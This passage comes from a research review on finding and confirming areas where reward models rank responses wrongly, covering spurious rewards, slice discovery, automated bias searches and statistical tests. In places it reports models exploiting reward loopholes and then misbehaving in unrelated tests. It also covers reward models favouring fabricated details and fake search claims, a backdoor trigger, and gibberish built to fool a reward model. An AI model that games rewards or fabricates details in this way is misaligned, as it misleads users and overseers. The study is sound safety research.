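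The outcome depended on which tasks entered the training data. Accuracy rose from about 14% to 67% with a filter that admitted only programs that ran successfully and printed the same output twice. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1%. Within about 200 steps, the solver's predictions agreed with one another almost perfectly and were almost all wrong.

Pu and colleagues also let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the filter. When they raised this share from 20% to 40%, accuracy on predicting outputs fell from 65.1% to 0.4%. An average that included other kinds of task was still 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, so the drop was not visible in that average.

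The researchers note that Youden's index was positive throughout, at 0.6 when 40% of failing programs passed the filter. They infer that self-play can collapse even when the index is well above zero, the threshold that Rad and colleagues derived. But the index here measures how well the filter separates valid programs from invalid ones, whereas Rad and colleagues' index applies to the marks given to answers. The result does not contradict their theory, because the agreement reward can be inverted on a task however good the filter is.

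A reward based on the program's real output did not prevent the collapse either. Without the filter, the model proposed programs whose output changed from run to run, and the reward became uninformative. In a small artificial language where every program has exactly one output, the same reward kept accuracy close to its starting level of 53%, while the agreement reward lowered it to as little as 18%.

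### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

The strongest apparent counter-evidence is Shao and colleagues' 2025 work on "spurious rewards". Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Even rewards for incorrect answers, which are inverted where random rewards are not, improved accuracy substantially.

The gains were largely specific to that model and benchmark. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer maths competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved a lot, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved little or got somewhat worse.

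Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model. They argue that it amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code, even when the reward contains no information.
- *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to benchmark questions in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards brought stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that such training activates memorised answers.
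- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It reports gains on models other than Qwen and with training data that it considers uncontaminated, and it finds the effect of clipping too small to act as a learning signal. It suggests that the model's initial strength matters more.

Part of the improvement may also be due to low starting scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format sharply lowered the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models, so those scores probably understated what the models could do.

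More recent work supports the idea that random rewards can bring out existing abilities. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper attributes this to the instruction prompting useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

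These results mean that accuracy can rise during training for reasons unrelated to the reward, so they do not show that an inverted reward teaches a model to reason. The rise can also hide damage from an inversion, so an experiment on inverted rewards needs a comparison run with random rewards, preferably on a benchmark newer than the model.

### Does the damage spread?

A habit learned from a faulty reward can spread to prompts where that reward never applied. The clearest example is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

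OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. When OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", this reward tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so its responses mentioned the word about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses did.

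The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also found many such words in the examples it later used to train GPT-5.5, so the habit could pass from one model to the next through the first model's outputs. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

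This incident shows that the reward was biased, but not that it was inverted. OpenAI does not report whether the responses with creature words were worse than the others, and it says a single "little goblin" could be harmless.

Training on faulty rewards can also lead to more serious misbehaviour outside the training tasks. Researchers at Anthropic trained models in programming environments with loopholes that let them earn reward without doing the task. Models that learned to use the loopholes then misbehaved in unrelated tests, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced this in a simpler environment, with four or five training runs per setting. Exploiting the reward made the models more misaligned, while training in a version without the loopholes did not.

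Other attempts found weaker effects. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports models that exploited their rewards without becoming severely misaligned. The choice of model may partly explain why results differ. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 models tended not to carry cheating over from one problem to another, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

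The rewards in these environments were lenient, in that cheating through a loophole earned as much as an honest solution. No one has tested whether the effects of an inverted reward on one subject would spread in the same way, or whether correct rewards on other subjects would hold them back. Lv and colleagues' results suggest they would be held back in Qwen2.5-7B, but the creature words show that a habit rewarded under one prompt can also appear under others.

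## How can unknown inverted areas be found?

Automated searches can uncover inverted areas that nobody suspected, but no practical search is guaranteed to find them all. Some methods start from a reward model's errors and look for what those errors have in common. Others propose a bias, write pairs to test it and then refine the proposal.

### What the search has to find

Suppose an auditor has thousands of preference pairs with reference judgments and has flagged every pair the reward model ranks wrongly. The auditor needs a describable rule that selects pairs without using the flags, and more than half of the selected pairs must be ones the auditor flagged.

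Slice discovery, the broader task of finding subsets of data (slices) where a model performs poorly, usually doesn't require the model to be inverted there. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a slice as a failure if the model does worse there than elsewhere by a chosen amount, such as 10 percentage points of accuracy. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) similarly requires the average loss on a slice to exceed the overall average by some threshold. A reward model with 92% accuracy overall and 75% on legal questions could meet either standard without being inverted on legal questions, since reversing its rankings there would lower its accuracy to 25%.

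A search for inversions can instead rank slices by how much a reversal would help. If a slice makes up a share w of the pairs and the model's accuracy on it is a, reversing the verdicts there changes overall accuracy by

D = w(1 − 2a).

D is positive only when a is below one half. For a slice with 4% of the pairs and 30% accuracy, D is 1.6 percentage points. If the legal questions made up 10% of the pairs, their D would be −5 points. Ranking by D also favours larger slices, whereas ranking by error rate alone can put tiny slices with a few unlucky errors near the top.

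### Three ways to group errors

Domino groups inputs that look alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way. It has three steps:

1. A pretrained network converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. Domino uses networks trained on images or medical recordings together with text, so a phrase and an image can be compared directly.
2. A statistical model sorts the inputs into clusters with similar embeddings, correct labels and predictions. One setting controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embeddings.
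3. Domino compares each cluster's average embedding with those of thousands of phrases and returns the closest phrase as a description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known weak slice. Domino accurately identified 36% of these slices. The task is difficult partly because a model may have weak slices besides the known one, so the researchers also used simulated models whose remaining errors were random.

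*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, a method that groups errors by cause instead. InfEmbed estimates how much the loss on a test example would change if the model were retrained without a given training example. It compresses these influences into a short list of numbers for each test example and clusters the lists. Examples in the same cluster should be wrong for the same reason, and the most harmful training examples help identify it.

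The cause can be hard to guess from the cluster alone. One cluster from an image classifier contained mostly vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that did the most harm all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake.

A second version of InfEmbed is better for finding inversions because the user sets a maximum accuracy and a minimum size for the clusters. It splits the data repeatedly until it finds clusters that meet both conditions or the clusters become too small. Setting the maximum accuracy to 50% would make it return only clusters on which the model is usually wrong.

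A test on news articles shows, though, that such groups are not necessarily inverted slices. The classifier had 93% accuracy, with 475 errors on 7,600 articles. InfEmbed found nine clusters with at most 10% accuracy each. Together they held 452 articles with 3% accuracy, so they contained about 438 of the 475 errors and only about 14 correct predictions. The method had mostly grouped the errors together, which it could do because its clustering uses the correct labels.

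In one pile, the model had labelled 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they named countries. To find out whether "business stories that name a country" is a weak slice, an auditor would have to test the model on all such stories, including those it got right. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that people often make mistakes at this step, even when a group looks coherent. Another pile seemed to contain labelling mistakes. Its 139 articles were about technology companies, and the dataset filed them under science while the model filed them under business.

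Yu and colleagues search directly for a group that is both error-prone and compact. They embed the examples, connect each to its nearest neighbours, and give each example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights maximise

Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where lᵢ is the model's loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. The first term favours errors, the second favours groups of neighbours, and λ sets the balance between them. The total weight may not exceed a chosen share of the dataset. The examples with the largest weights form the slice, and removing them and repeating the search gives the next one.

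To look for inversions, we could set lᵢ to +1 for a wrongly ranked pair and −1 for a correctly ranked one. If every weight were 0 or 1, the first term divided by the number of pairs would then equal D. The search would return a group of the chosen size even if the model had no inverted slice.

In the method's test on online comments, a classifier recognised 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% in the slice that the search found, which consisted mostly of comments with a positive attitude to minority groups. The search covered only comments already labelled toxic, so the low figure does not establish that the classifier is inverted for all comments of this kind. Reversing its verdict on every comment that speaks well of a minority would wrongly mark many harmless comments as toxic.

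### From images to pairs of texts

Researchers developed these three methods for models that judge one input at a time, and none of the three studies tested a reward model. Applying them to preference pairs requires a decision about what to group:

| What the search groups | Example of a rule it could find | Can the rule be applied without a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The question is about tax law | Yes |
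| Differences between the chosen and rejected responses | The rejected response is longer | No |
| Differences between the higher-scored and lower-scored responses | The model prefers a much longer response | Yes |

The last option uses the reward model's verdict but not the reference judgment. If fewer than half of the verdicts in favour of a much longer response are correct, an auditor can reverse such verdicts on new pairs.

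InfEmbed's formula carries over to pairs almost unchanged, because the Bradley-Terry loss also has a gradient. Let d be the reward model's internal state for the chosen response minus its state for the rejected one, and m the margin. If we consider only the output layer and ignore a rescaling step, the similarity between pairs 1 and 2 is

(1 − σ(m₁)) × (1 − σ(m₂)) × (d₁ · d₂).

Two pairs are similar if the model misjudges both badly and the difference d between the chosen and rejected responses points in the same direction in both. For equal values of d₁ · d₂, two pairs with margins of −2 are about 55 times as similar as two with margins of +2. Because d depends on which response people chose, the method would find biases such as "the rejected response is longer" more readily than rules that a working system could apply.

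The methods also differ in the access they need. Domino needs only the model's outputs and a suitable embedding. InfEmbed needs the model's gradients and its training data, so an outside auditor could not use it on a model trained on private preference data. All the methods need test pairs that contain the failure.

The reward model's own internal state may be a good starting point for the embedding, because many inversions probably come from misleading cues, and a model that relies on a cue has to represent it somewhere. In Domino's tests, a classifier's internal state was usually a poor basis for finding weak slices, but it did much better when a misleading cue caused the weakness. On those slices, simply sorting examples by correct label and prediction also beat Domino's clustering, so reading a sample of the reward model's errors is a reasonable first step.

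A single representation can still miss a bias. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that flagging errors picks up mislabelled and difficult examples along with real biases. Its method, which is for classifiers, generates candidate divisions of the data from several representations, then tests each division in the model's own representation. An auditor of reward models could do the same with several text embeddings.

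### An automated search for biases

Slice discovery can only sort existing pairs. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy instead use language models to propose biases and write pairs to test them. This search doesn't require access to the reward model's weights or training data.

The paper tests for biases using counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses should differ only in some attribute A. R(A) is the average reward of the version with A minus that of the version without it. J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with A, counting ties as half. A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, which means that the reward model favours A on average but the judge more often prefers the version without it.

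The researchers wrote 20 topics, including Python debugging, medical advice, dream interpretation and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory. Language models turned each topic into specific situations and then into prompts. The researchers ran the search separately on each topic because a reward model may reward an attribute in one setting and not in another.

For each topic, the search went as follows:

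1. Six open language models, with about 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.
2. Another language model compared answers to the same prompt and listed attributes that were more common in the high-scoring ones. The instructions did not mention reward model biases, to avoid steering it towards well-known examples.
3. After merging similar proposals, the search kept 64 attributes. A language model rewrote answers to include each attribute, changing as little else as possible, and the search measured R(A) and J(A).
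4. The search kept the attributes with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A), and a language model wrote four variations on each survivor.
5. The search tested the variations in the same way, for five rounds of testing in total.

The next step tested the surviving attributes on new prompts, using three rewriting models from different companies. A rewrite can change more than intended, so an effect that appears with several rewriters is more likely to come from the attribute itself. Removing duplicates and attributes that people might not mind left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had statistically significant effects for both the reward model and the judge.

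The candidates were often narrow and unexpected. They included ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to have run a search, and suggesting a mental health professional to someone who asks about a conspiracy theory. One rewrite of an answer about a newspaper's correction added a made-up quotation from an editor to a sentence saying that no information was available.

The preference for triple spaces shows how the search can arrive at something that nobody would have thought to test. One sampled answer to a political question contained a typing error, which led to a series of related attributes:

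| Round | Attribute | Average change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra space between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward model's score, so a search that dropped every attribute with a negative effect would not have reached the others. The figures come from the small batches of prompts used during the search. In a wider check with 240 prompts per topic, the preference for triple spaces appeared in most topics that called for conversational text.

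The researchers found the bias toward made-up details by following up on a result from the automated search. For questions about invented events, the search had turned up the attribute "a brief quotation attributed to a named official or agency". The researchers suspected a broader problem and wrote a new attribute by hand, which was the inclusion of specific, subtly false details about the event. As described earlier, these details raised the reward by 2.52 points, with a margin of error of 0.51, although Claude preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs. An automated search can therefore lead to a bias while describing only a special case of it.

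If the reward model scores the version with made-up details higher in a share s of pairs, it disagrees with Claude, the judge, on at least s − 15.6% of them, ignoring ties. When s exceeds 65.6%, they disagree on more than half of the pairs, so the bias must also be an inversion relative to the judge. We can't tell from the average of 2.52 points whether s is that high.

The researchers tested what the search might miss by adding artificial biases to a reward model, such as a preference for answers that begin with "Sure". The first step could still propose the right attribute when random noise in the scores was much larger than the bias. It did best when a good share of the sampled answers had the attribute and a good share lacked it, and it cannot propose an attribute that appears in none of them. Variations can add missing attributes, such as triple spaces, which none of the original answers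 to the political questions contained.

Several rounds of variation also seemed to work better than one large round. With 320 attributes tested in every case, five rounds gave the strongest results, followed by three rounds and then one. But the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any results.

The prompts were synthetic, and the main results cover one reward model. Sampling from the policy first, as Zhang's audit of Python test suites did, would show which of these attributes the policy produces and could be rewarded for.

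*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest why a reward model scored one of two responses higher. A second model adds the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. The first model then trains on which of its suggestions passed.

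This training helped, but most suggestions still failed at least one of the two tests. For one reward model, 48.4% of the best explainer's suggestions passed both, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o without the training. For two other reward models, the best trained explainers reached 41.4% and 45.3%. The tests also show only what the reward model scores highly, not whether those scores are wrong, so He and colleagues add a separate step that picks out behaviours unrelated to quality.

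### Searching the preference data

An auditor can also look for misleading cues in preference data before testing any reward model. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched the pairs in RewardBench 2 for such cues. In the pairs that test whether a response stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest cues involved features such as length and formatting and pointed to the rejected response. In the safety pairs, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly.

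These cues suggest where to look, because a model that follows a cue will be wrong wherever the cue favors the worse response. But the safety result also reveals a gap in the benchmark. If apologetic refusals always have the same label, the benchmark can't test what a reward model does when such a refusal should have the opposite label.

### Looking inside the reward model

Another approach is to list what the reward model responds to internally. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a long list of features. Only a few features are active for any one text, and many of them correspond to something people can recognise, such as a web address or an apology.

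In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They found about 32,000 features in each of six layers. For 2,000 pairs with large score differences, they used a fast approximation to pick the 300 features with the most effect on the reward, then switched these off one at a time to measure each one's effect directly.

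Several features had little to do with quality. Web addresses lowered the reward so much that an answer with a made-up address scored below an unrelated fact about Paris. On simple factual questions, such as how many planets the solar system has, adding a statement that the user was right and the assistant was wrong raised the reward. Switching off the relevant features reduced these effects but did not remove them, so the features explained only part of the model's behaviour.

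A reader of the post counted how often these cues appeared in the training data. In 940 pairs, only the rejected response contained a web address, and in 199 only the chosen one did. Always preferring the response without an address would be right in 82.5% of these pairs. The cue is useful on average, and an inversion could occur in the 199 exceptions. The split was much closer for the phrase "I don't know", which appeared only in the rejected response in 230 pairs and only in the chosen one in 165.

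Comparing features with human preferences makes the search more direct. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) ran a reward model on RM-Bench, had GPT-4o describe its features, and sorted them by whether they were more active in the responses people preferred or in the others. If a feature raises the reward but is more active in worse responses, the texts that activate it are a candidate for an inverted slice. Such features may be hard to find. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched for undesirable features that raise the reward, but had less success than with their black-box search.

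Sparse autoencoders are better at recognising kinds of failure that an auditor already knows. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* trained small classifiers to tell ordinary pairs of responses from pairs edited to reverse the reward model's ranking. For one Skywork model and edits that only paraphrased the responses, the classifier was 94.6% accurate with sparse features and 50.9% accurate with the raw internal state. For a model with a backdoor, it detected the trigger with 92.7% accuracy using sparse features and 54.3% using the raw state.

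This detector learns from examples of each kind of reversal, so it cannot be relied on to find new kinds. It could also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If 1% of pairs were reversed and the detector was 94.6% accurate on both reversed and normal pairs, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

### Adversarial searches

An adversarial search trains a language model to write text that gets an undeservedly high reward. Bukharin and colleagues earlier trained a model to produce readable responses that one reward model scored high and others did not. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, dropped the requirement that the text be readable. They attacked the same Skywork model that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy examined, and nearly all the meaningless text their attack produced outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

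These failures are serious, but they do not identify an inverted slice. The reward model correctly ranks typical pairs in which one response is gibberish, since random gibberish scored far below GPT-5's answers. It fails only on the rare strings that the attack found, and no simple description separates those from other gibberish.

An auditor can edit such a string one attribute at a time to see what raises the score. Even if no general rule emerges, the string is still an example of what a policy might find under strong optimisation.

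### Why no search can cover everything

Reversing a reward model's verdicts on a slice amounts to predicting that the model is wrong on that slice and right everywhere else. The share of pairs for which this prediction is correct equals the model's overall accuracy plus D. Finding an inverted slice therefore means finding a rule that predicts the model's errors better than always guessing that the model is right.

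If a reward model's overall accuracy is 50%, finding an inverted area is what learning theorists call weak agnostic learning. Some rule in a given class predicts a label noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find a rule that also does so, without assuming anything about where the labels came from. Higher overall accuracy does not remove the problem, because accuracy may still be 50% on some part of the inputs, with an inverted area inside that part.

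Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu proved in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018) that checking whether a classifier treats every subgroup in a class fairly is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which is hard in the worst case even for simple classes of rules. They were concerned with classifiers that treat each race and each sex fairly but discriminate against a combination of the two. A reward model could likewise be 80% accurate on Python questions and 80% accurate on beginners' questions, but only 20% accurate on beginners' Python questions.

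The main obstacle is computation rather than data. Suppose an auditor records 50 yes-or-no attributes for each pair, and a rule can require each attribute to be present or absent, or ignore it. That gives 3⁵⁰ rules, or about 7 × 10²³. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 293,000 randomly drawn pairs are enough to estimate D for every rule to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But a computer that checked a billion rules per second would need more than 20 million years to check them all.

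The theorem concerns the worst case, and practical searches often succeed. An auditor can use new pairs to test any candidate slice that a search finds, but an inverted slice may still exist even if the search finds nothing.

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration, two ideas from research on fairness, make the goal of full coverage precise. Both compare y, which is 1 if the first response in a randomly ordered pair is better and 0 otherwise, with p, the reward model's probability that the first is better. Multiaccuracy requires y − p to average close to zero on every slice in a chosen class, with more tolerance for smaller slices. Multicalibration requires this separately for the pairs in each slice that share a value of p.

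Multicalibration on slices of prompts rules out an inversion, up to the tolerance, but multiaccuracy does not. Because the responses are in random order, the first response to a physics question is better half the time and p averages one half, so the model satisfies multiaccuracy on physics questions however badly it ranks the responses. Multicalibration requires that among physics pairs with p near 0.8, the first response is better about 80% of the time, and that the same holds at every other level of confidence, so the higher-scored response is usually the better one.

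Algorithms for achieving either property repeatedly look for a slice that violates it and correct the predictions there. Each round requires the same hard search, so the guarantee is only as good as the method used to find violations. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that Domino's clustering did better than a method based on multiaccuracy on rare and mislabelled slices of photographs.

An auditor can test every rule if the class of rules is small enough. With 50 attributes and at most two conditions per rule, there are 5,000 rules, which a computer can check in moments. About 61,000 pairs would be enough to estimate D for each rule to within 2 points. The auditor could then say whether any of these rules picks out a large inverted slice, for this mix of prompts and these reference judgments. The audit could still miss a slice with 1% of the pairs, even if the model ranked every pair in it wrongly,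 because its D would be only 1 point.

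## How can an auditor confirm that a suspected area is inverted?

To confirm an inversion, an auditor can describe the suspected area in words, collect new preference pairs that fit the description, and check whether the reward model ranks reliably fewer than half of them correctly. The pairs that raised the suspicion can't confirm the inversion, because the search selected them partly because the model had ranked them incorrectly.

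### A test on new pairs

Suppose a search suggests that a reward model is inverted on questions about tax law. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write down a rule that someone else could apply, such as "the user asks how a tax rule applies to their own case". Fix the number of pairs and the significance threshold at the same time, because adding pairs until the result looks significant produces extra false alarms.
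2. Collect new prompts that fit the rule, with two responses to each. The best source is the policy that developers plan to train, since an inversion does harm only on responses that the policy writes.
3. Have qualified people choose the better response in each pair. They should see the responses in random order and should not know the reward model's scores or which bias the auditor suspects.
4. Count how often the reward model agrees with them, and test whether its true accuracy is below 50%.
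5. Repeat the test with responses from a different language model or, for edited pairs, with a different rewriter.

For that last step, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy required an effect to appear with at least two of their three rewriters. They took the second-smallest of the three p-values, doubled it, and multiplied the result by the number of candidates, 17. P-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4 would give 0.0068, which is below their threshold of 0.01.

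Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also checked whether the edits had worked. Depending on the attribute, 77.3% to 99.9% of the rewrites contained what the rewriter was supposed to add. A third of the original answers already praised the user's vigilance, so many of the pairs for that attribute did not differ as intended. An auditor should make the same checks, but test the share of pairs ranked correctly rather than the average change in reward that the researchers tested.

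### How many pairs does the test need?

Suppose the reward model ranks 16 of 50 new pairs correctly. If its true accuracy were 50%, the probability of 16 or fewer correct rankings would be about 0.008, which is the one-sided p-value. That is strong evidence of inversion if the auditor tested only this slice. But if the auditor tested 100 such slices and the model's true accuracy were 50% on all of them, the chance of at least one result this low would be 54%.

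The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 for 100 slices. The result of 16 correct rankings out of 50 does not meet this stricter threshold, which would require 13 or fewer.

For a true accuracy a, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = [(0.5 z + 0.84 √(a(1 − a))) / (0.5 − a)]²,

where z is 1.645 for a threshold of 0.05 and 3.29 for 0.0005. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the inversion if it exists.

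| True accuracy on the slice | Pairs for a single test | Pairs per slice when testing 100 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 44 |
| 30% | 36 | 103 |
| 35% | 67 | 186 |
| 40% | 152 | 423 |
| 45% | 616 | 1,704 |

Testing all 100 slices at 186 pairs each would take 18,600 new pairs. An auditor can collect far fewer by using existing data to choose, say, the ten most suspicious slices and collecting new pairs only for those. The threshold is then 0.005, and each of the ten slices needs about 127 pairs.

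These figures assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs from the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their errors, n pairs provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent pairs. For example, if 200 pairs come from 50 prompts and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to 80 independent pairs.

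An auditor who only wants a list of slices to investigate can use a looser standard. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that wrongly flagging a group is less serious than wrongly certifying that a model performs well on it. It therefore controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For 100 slices and a 10% limit on that rate, the auditor sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.001 × k, and flags the first k slices. The procedure would flag the slice with 16 correct out of 50 if at least seven others had p-values no larger than its own.

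The looser standard still protects an auditor when no area is inverted. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that every flag is then false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of flagging anything.

### Why suspected slices look worse than they are

An auditor who picks the slice with the most errors is partly selecting for bad luck. Suppose a reward model is 60% accurate on each of 100 slices, and the auditor has 50 pairs from each. At least one slice will almost certainly score below 50%, and the lowest will typically score about 43%. On new pairs from that slice, the model would score around 60%.

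The standard remedy is to search one part of the data and test on the rest. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) notes that this requires no assumptions but leaves less data for each step, so the test may miss real effects. *Chiseling* (2025) uses the data more efficiently. It starts with a broad region and repeatedly shrinks it, using only data outside the remaining region to choose each cut. The examples still inside have not influenced the choice, so they can serve as a fresh sample for the test.

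Apart from bad luck, a search may also mislead by picking the failures out of a group and leaving the successes behind. *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, by Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, measured in 2023 how often this misleads people. Fifteen computer science students looked at 60 sets of photographs on which an object detector had done badly. The slice discovery algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot had each produced 20 of the sets, and the other 20 were random samples of the detector's errors. For each set, three students saw the top 20 photographs and described the kind of picture on which they thought the detector failed.

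The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each of the 180 descriptions, including ones the detector had handled correctly. They labelled up to 40 matches by hand. A description counted as correct if the detector's accuracy on the matches was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that type of object.

The researchers found enough photographs to check 136 descriptions, of which 70 (51%) were correct. The share correct was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant.

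A convincing description, one that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, was no more likely to be right (60%) than descriptions of the two algorithms' sets overall (61%). All three students gave the same description for only a quarter of those sets.

Even a correct description in this study marked only a weak group, not necessarily an inverted one.

### Testing the complete group

To test a description properly, an auditor needs a sample drawn from all the texts that fit it, including those the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong et al., 2024) presents a tool for this called SemSlicer. The user names a criterion, such as "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question, usually with eight worked examples. A language model then answers the question for every text in the dataset.

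SemSlicer finds texts that a keyword search would miss. A search for the word "location" found 6% of the hotel reviews that discussed location, and a longer, hand-picked list of phrases found 65%. SemSlicer could sort 6,000 online comments without human help for at most $1.70 per criterion, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

The sorting made many mistakes when Yang and colleagues tested it on 26 groups whose members they already knew. The average F1 score, which combines the share of relevant texts found with the share of found texts that are relevant, was 71.6% for the best automatic version and 75.9% when a person edited the instructions.

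SemSlicer's sorting was still accurate enough to find weak groups. On seven of the 26 groups, a classifier was significantly less accurate than on its dataset as a whole, and SemSlicer identified all seven. It also raised one false alarm, on comments about gay people, where the classifier's accuracy was 70.6% on the true group but 63.8% on SemSlicer's version of it. An error of that size could move a group's measured accuracy across 50%, so an auditor should check a sample of the sorting by hand.

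The lowest accuracy among the 26 groups was 47.3%, on comments about disabled people. That group had roughly 485 comments, so its accuracy was only slightly more than one standard error below 50%, and even this weakest group was not clearly inverted.

To apply the method to a reward model, the auditor would show the language model the prompt, and the responses if the rule concerns them, but not the scores. The auditor may need to revise the rule after seeing what it selects. One researcher who tried SemSlicer began with texts about gender, realised while reading them that they were really interested in power imbalance, and changed the criterion. Revising the rule this way is sensible during exploration, but the revised rule needs a new set of test pairs.

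Later work has not settled how well such tools perform. *HiBug2* (2025) found no standard procedure for evaluating them, partly because people define the same group in different ways. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduced a benchmark with expert annotations, but for vision tasks. Johnson's and Yang's studies also tested classifiers, so it is unknown how often descriptions of a reward model's errors are accurate.

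### Random and systematic errors in the labels

Random label errors cannot create an inversion while fewer than half the labels are wrong, but they do pull measured accuracy towards 50%. If each label is wrong with probability e, measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

A real inversion therefore takes more pairs to confirm. The table shows the effect for a slice with a true accuracy of 35%.

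| Share of labels wrong | Measured accuracy | Pairs for a single test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 67 |
| 10% | 38% | 105 |
| 20% | 41% | 189 |
| 30% | 44% | 427 |
| 40% | 47% | 1,715 |

An auditor can estimate the label error rate, e, by having two people label the same pairs independently. They will agree on a fraction 1 − 2e(1 − e) of the pairs. For example, the 56.1% agreement in Wu's study implies that about a third of the labels were wrong, if both sets were equally noisy.

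Taking the majority of three labels per pair reduces an error rate of 30% to 21.6%, so the test needs 211 pairs instead of 427. But those 211 pairs require 633 labels, so labeling 427 pairs once each is more efficient unless new pairs are hard to obtain.

Systematic labeling errors are more dangerous because they can make an accurate reward model look inverted. If 70% of the labels on a slice are wrong, a reward model that is right on 90% of the pairs will have a measured accuracy of 34%. This could happen on pairs built to exploit a human weakness. For example, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people sometimes prefer sycophantic answers to truthful ones. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

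Code tests have systematic errors too. Zhang notes that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so rerunning it does not help. Zhang also cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Before using tests as a reference, an auditor should read some of the programs on which the tests and the reward model disagree.

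Human judgment alone may not be enough to confirm an inversion. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) says that both people and AI annotators find it hard to compare long factual answers, advanced code and maths. It also warns that annotators who check only correctness may overlook other qualities, such as readability. If the suspected area is tax questions, for example, the auditor might use accountants who can look up the relevant rules.

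### Can a language model supply the judgments?

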